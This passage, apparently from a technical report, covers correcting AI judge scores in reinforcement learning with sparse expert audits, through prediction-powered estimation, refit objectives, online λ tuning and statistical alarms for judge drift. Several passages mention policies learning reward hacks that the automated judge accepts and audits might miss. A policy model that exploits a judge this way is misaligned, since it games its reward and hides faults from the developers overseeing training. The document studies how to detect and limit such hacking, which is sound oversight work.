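If b is zero, the best share of labels to use for training is α/(α + 1), which is a third for α = 0.5. If b is positive, the best share is smaller and falls towards zero as n grows, because later labels can reduce the noise but can hardly improve the model. Training is better than averaging the labels alone only if the model explains a larger share of the labels' variance than the share of labels used to train it. In their tests on wine ratings, the combined method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than averaging alone to reach the same accuracy.

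Correcting first makes it unnecessary to divide the labels between correction and retraining, because the same labels can be used to correct rewards now and retrain the judge later. It is still useful to reserve some labels for checking a new judge before it scores anything, or for checking the trained policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a check of the trained policy on 100 reserved science questions, whose labels never trained the reward model. The annotator preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 and the original model's on 6, and called the rest ties or was unsure. The annotator agreed with GPT-4o, the automated grader, on 69 of the 72 questions where both had a clear preference. These results suggest that the policy improved overall, but 100 comparisons could easily miss a rare reward hack.

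Reserved audits become a less reliable test if the developer keeps using them to choose between judges, because each choice adapts the judge to those labels. They also test the judge on outputs from a particular policy, so a run needs new reserved audits as the policy changes.

### What the refit should minimise

If the correction will remove the judge's bias, the refit should minimize the noise of the update rather than the number of errors. As before, this noise is the sum of ((1 − p)/p) · w²(y − f)² over all outputs, where w is an output's weight in the update. An error therefore adds more noise when it is on an output that experts rarely audit or that moves the policy a lot.

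Suppose the developer audits suspicious outputs with probability p = 0.5 and all others with p = 0.05, so the factor (1 − p)/p is 1 for suspicious outputs and 19 for others. One judge makes 10 errors, all on other outputs. Another makes 40 errors on suspicious outputs and 2 on others. With equal weights w, the first judge's variance is 190 and the second's is 40 + 38 = 78. The second judge makes about four times as many errors but gives a less noisy correction, because nearly all of its errors are on suspicious outputs, half of which experts audit.

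The developer has labels only for audited outputs, so each label has to stand in for 1/p outputs. The refit then minimises the sum over audited outputs of

((1 − p)/p²) · w²(y − f)².

A label from an output with p = 0.05 counts 190 times as much as one with p = 0.5. A refit for ordinary accuracy would weight each label by 1/p, so the first label would count ten times as much as the second. When labels are scarce, the large weights can let a few rarely audited outputs dominate the fit.

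Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, brought this idea from research on missing labels to reinforcement learning. They use records of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another policy would perform. Like the corrected reward, their estimator adds a weighted residual from the records to a model's prediction. Earlier work fitted the model to predict rewards, whereas they choose its parameters to minimise the variance of the final estimate. The estimate remains unbiased because they know the probabilities of the recorded decisions and use separate data to fit the model and to evaluate the policy.

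The aim also differs from accuracy when the judge's error is constant. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions are always too low by the same amount. Its squared error may be large, but any sample of labels is enough to measure the error exactly, so it adds no noise to the corrected mean. They therefore train the model to minimise the variance of its residuals instead of their mean square. On the wine ratings, this lowered the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. In theory, the two aims lead to the same solution if the model can freely shift all its predictions by a constant, but they differ in practice when data are scarce or training stops early.

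When training a policy, the effect of a constant judge error depends on how the developer samples the audits. If experts audit whole groups, a constant error within a group cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the judge only has to get the differences between outputs right. If they audit single outputs, the error adds noise. For example, if the judge scores everything 0.2 too high and experts audit each output with probability p = 0.05, an audit lowers that output's reward by 0.2/0.05 = 4 and leaves the other rewards in its group unchanged.

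*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that when estimating a mean, a judge should be evaluated by the variance that remains after tuning λ, the weight on its predictions. By this measure, a judge whose scores are all twice too large is no worse than one with the right scale, because tuning λ corrects the scale. But a judge chosen this way may be inaccurate when used without audits, so if the developer plans to stop the audits later, the refit should aim for accuracy.

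### Training on labels and predictions together

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, work out a complete method for training on a few true labels and many predicted ones. A fixed model, the teacher, predicts labels for all cases, and a second model, the student, learns from both. At each step, the student follows the gradient

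g = g_true + λ(g_unlabelled − g_labelled).

Here g_true is the average gradient on the labelled cases with their true labels. The other two terms use the teacher's predictions, the first on the unlabelled cases and the second on the labelled cases. As in prediction-powered inference, these two terms cancel on average, so the gradient is unbiased even if the teacher is wrong.

The best λ depends on the teacher. Let σ² limit the variance of a single case's gradient with its true label, and let σₑ² limit the variance of the difference between that gradient and the one with the teacher's label. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases per step and r = n/N, the value that minimises their bound on the noise is

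λ* = (1/(1 + r)) · σ²/(σ² + σₑ²).

If r = 0.05 and σₑ² is a quarter of σ², then λ* is 0.76. As the teacher gets worse, λ* falls towards zero, and the student learns mostly from the true labels.

In practice nobody knows σ² and σₑ², so Shoham and colleagues adjust λ during training. The expected squared length of an unbiased gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance. Only the variance depends on λ, so a change in λ that shortens the gradient on average also reduces the variance. After each update of the student, the method moves λ a little in the direction that would have shortened the latest gradient, keeping it between 0 and 1. The next step's λ therefore depends only on earlier data, as in the correct-first order. Shoham and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining gradient after T steps. Its main term shrinks like 1/√T, as it would with the best λ, and learning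 λ adds a term that shrinks like 1/T.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Shoham and colleagues corrupted the images of dogs, cats and deer and trained the teacher only on clean images. The student had 4,500 labelled and 40,500 unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two strong kinds of corruption.

| Training | Saturation: corrupted classes | Saturation: clean classes | Spatter: corrupted classes | Spatter: clean classes |
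|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.1 | 88.5 | 12.6 | 88.7 |
| True labels only | 62.9 | 88.4 | 13.9 | 88.5 |
| Both kinds of label, uncorrected | 62.6 | 88.4 | 13.8 | 88.6 |
| Corrected, λ set in advance | 67.9 | 85.1 | 56.4 | 85.5 |
| Corrected, λ tuned online | 72.9 | 87.8 | 58.1 | 88.3 |

The published table seems to swap the names of the two groups, since the totals add up only with the names reversed. Across five kinds of corruption at this strength, the online method beat training on true labels alone by 5 to 44 points on the corrupted classes and lost at most 0.6 points on the clean ones. The 44-point gain is hard to attribute to the correction. The teacher was wrong on almost seven of every eight spattered images in those classes, so its labels provided little useful information about them, and the labels-only model had true labels for some of these images. Differences in how well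 each training run converged may explain part of the gap.

In a test on artificial data, with 20 labels and a teacher that was badly biased on a fifth of the cases, the online method had an error of 2.47. The best fixed λ had an error of 2.45, but a developer could find that λ only by looking at the test results. The online method adjusted λ slowly. In another test, where the best λ was 0.63, the method started at 1 and had reached only 0.93 after 100 passes through the data, though it was at 0.62 after 1,000. A reinforcement learning run of 40 or 300 steps may end before λ settles, so the developer should start from a sensible value.

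A developer could use the same gradient to retrain the judge, with the old judge as the teacher and the new judge as the student. The new judge would learn from the old scores on all outputs and from expert labels on the audited ones, and on average it would not inherit the old judge's errors. The analysis assumes a fixed teacher. Shoham and colleagues state that the loss also stays unbiased when the teacher changes during training, but this requires fresh labels at each step. If the teacher has already trained on the labelled cases, its errors on them are too small, so the two prediction terms no longer cancel.

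Related work supports the general approach. *PPI-SVRG* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines predictions with another noise-reduction method and shows that poor predictions raise the error at which training levels off but do not slow how quickly training reaches that level. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar adjustment to evaluate models rather than train them, and relies on true labels when the automated judge is too inaccurate.

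### Residuals as a signal for the next refit

When the developer corrects rewards before retraining the judge, each new audit is also a fair test of the current judge, because the judge has not yet trained on that label. The developer can count the errors and retrain the judge when there are too many. Cai and colleagues track their judge's false-negative rate this way, using a moving average over recent checks so that the estimate follows the changing policy.

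A simple test compares the recent error count with the count expected from the error rate just after the last refit. In the running example, the refit judge makes 30 errors per 1,000 outputs, or 3%. Four steps produce 200 audits, which should contain about 6 errors. If the rate is still 3% and the audits are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, which gives the false-alarm rate for any threshold. The third column covers a run of 200 steps, or 50 separate four-step windows.

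| Errors in 200 audits that trigger a refit | False alarm per window | At least one false alarm in 50 windows | Chance of an alarm if the error rate has risen to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 1.8% | 60% | 98% |
| 15 or more | 0.1% | 6% | 91% |

A false alarm leads to only one unnecessary refit, so a developer with a small judge might accept the lower threshold. A missed alarm is also less serious with the correction, because the rewards become noisier but stay right on average. Checking after every label instead of every four steps requires stricter thresholds. Zrnic and Candès note that some of their results have versions that hold at all times at once, which would allow continuous checking at a fixed overall false-alarm rate.

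The starting rate of 3% must come from audits the judge has not trained on, such as a reserve or the first few steps after the refit. The judge might appear to make no errors on its own training labels, and the first few ordinary mistakes would then set off an alarm. If audit probabilities vary, each error must be weighted by 1/p, and the binomial figures no longer apply.

Counting accepted hacks and rejected correct outputs separately works better than averaging the residuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. The refit judge accepts 20 hacks and rejects 10 correct outputs, so its mean residual is −0.01. If it later accepted 60 hacks and rejected 50 correct outputs, the mean residual would be the same. The two counts would both rise, showing the developer that the judge had become both too generous and too strict. Each extra count adds another chance of a false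 alarm, so the thresholds again have to rise.

An alarm shows that the judge now makes more mistakes, but retraining may not fix them. If the error rate on fresh audits stays high after retraining, the policy may have moved to outputs that the judge cannot tell apart.
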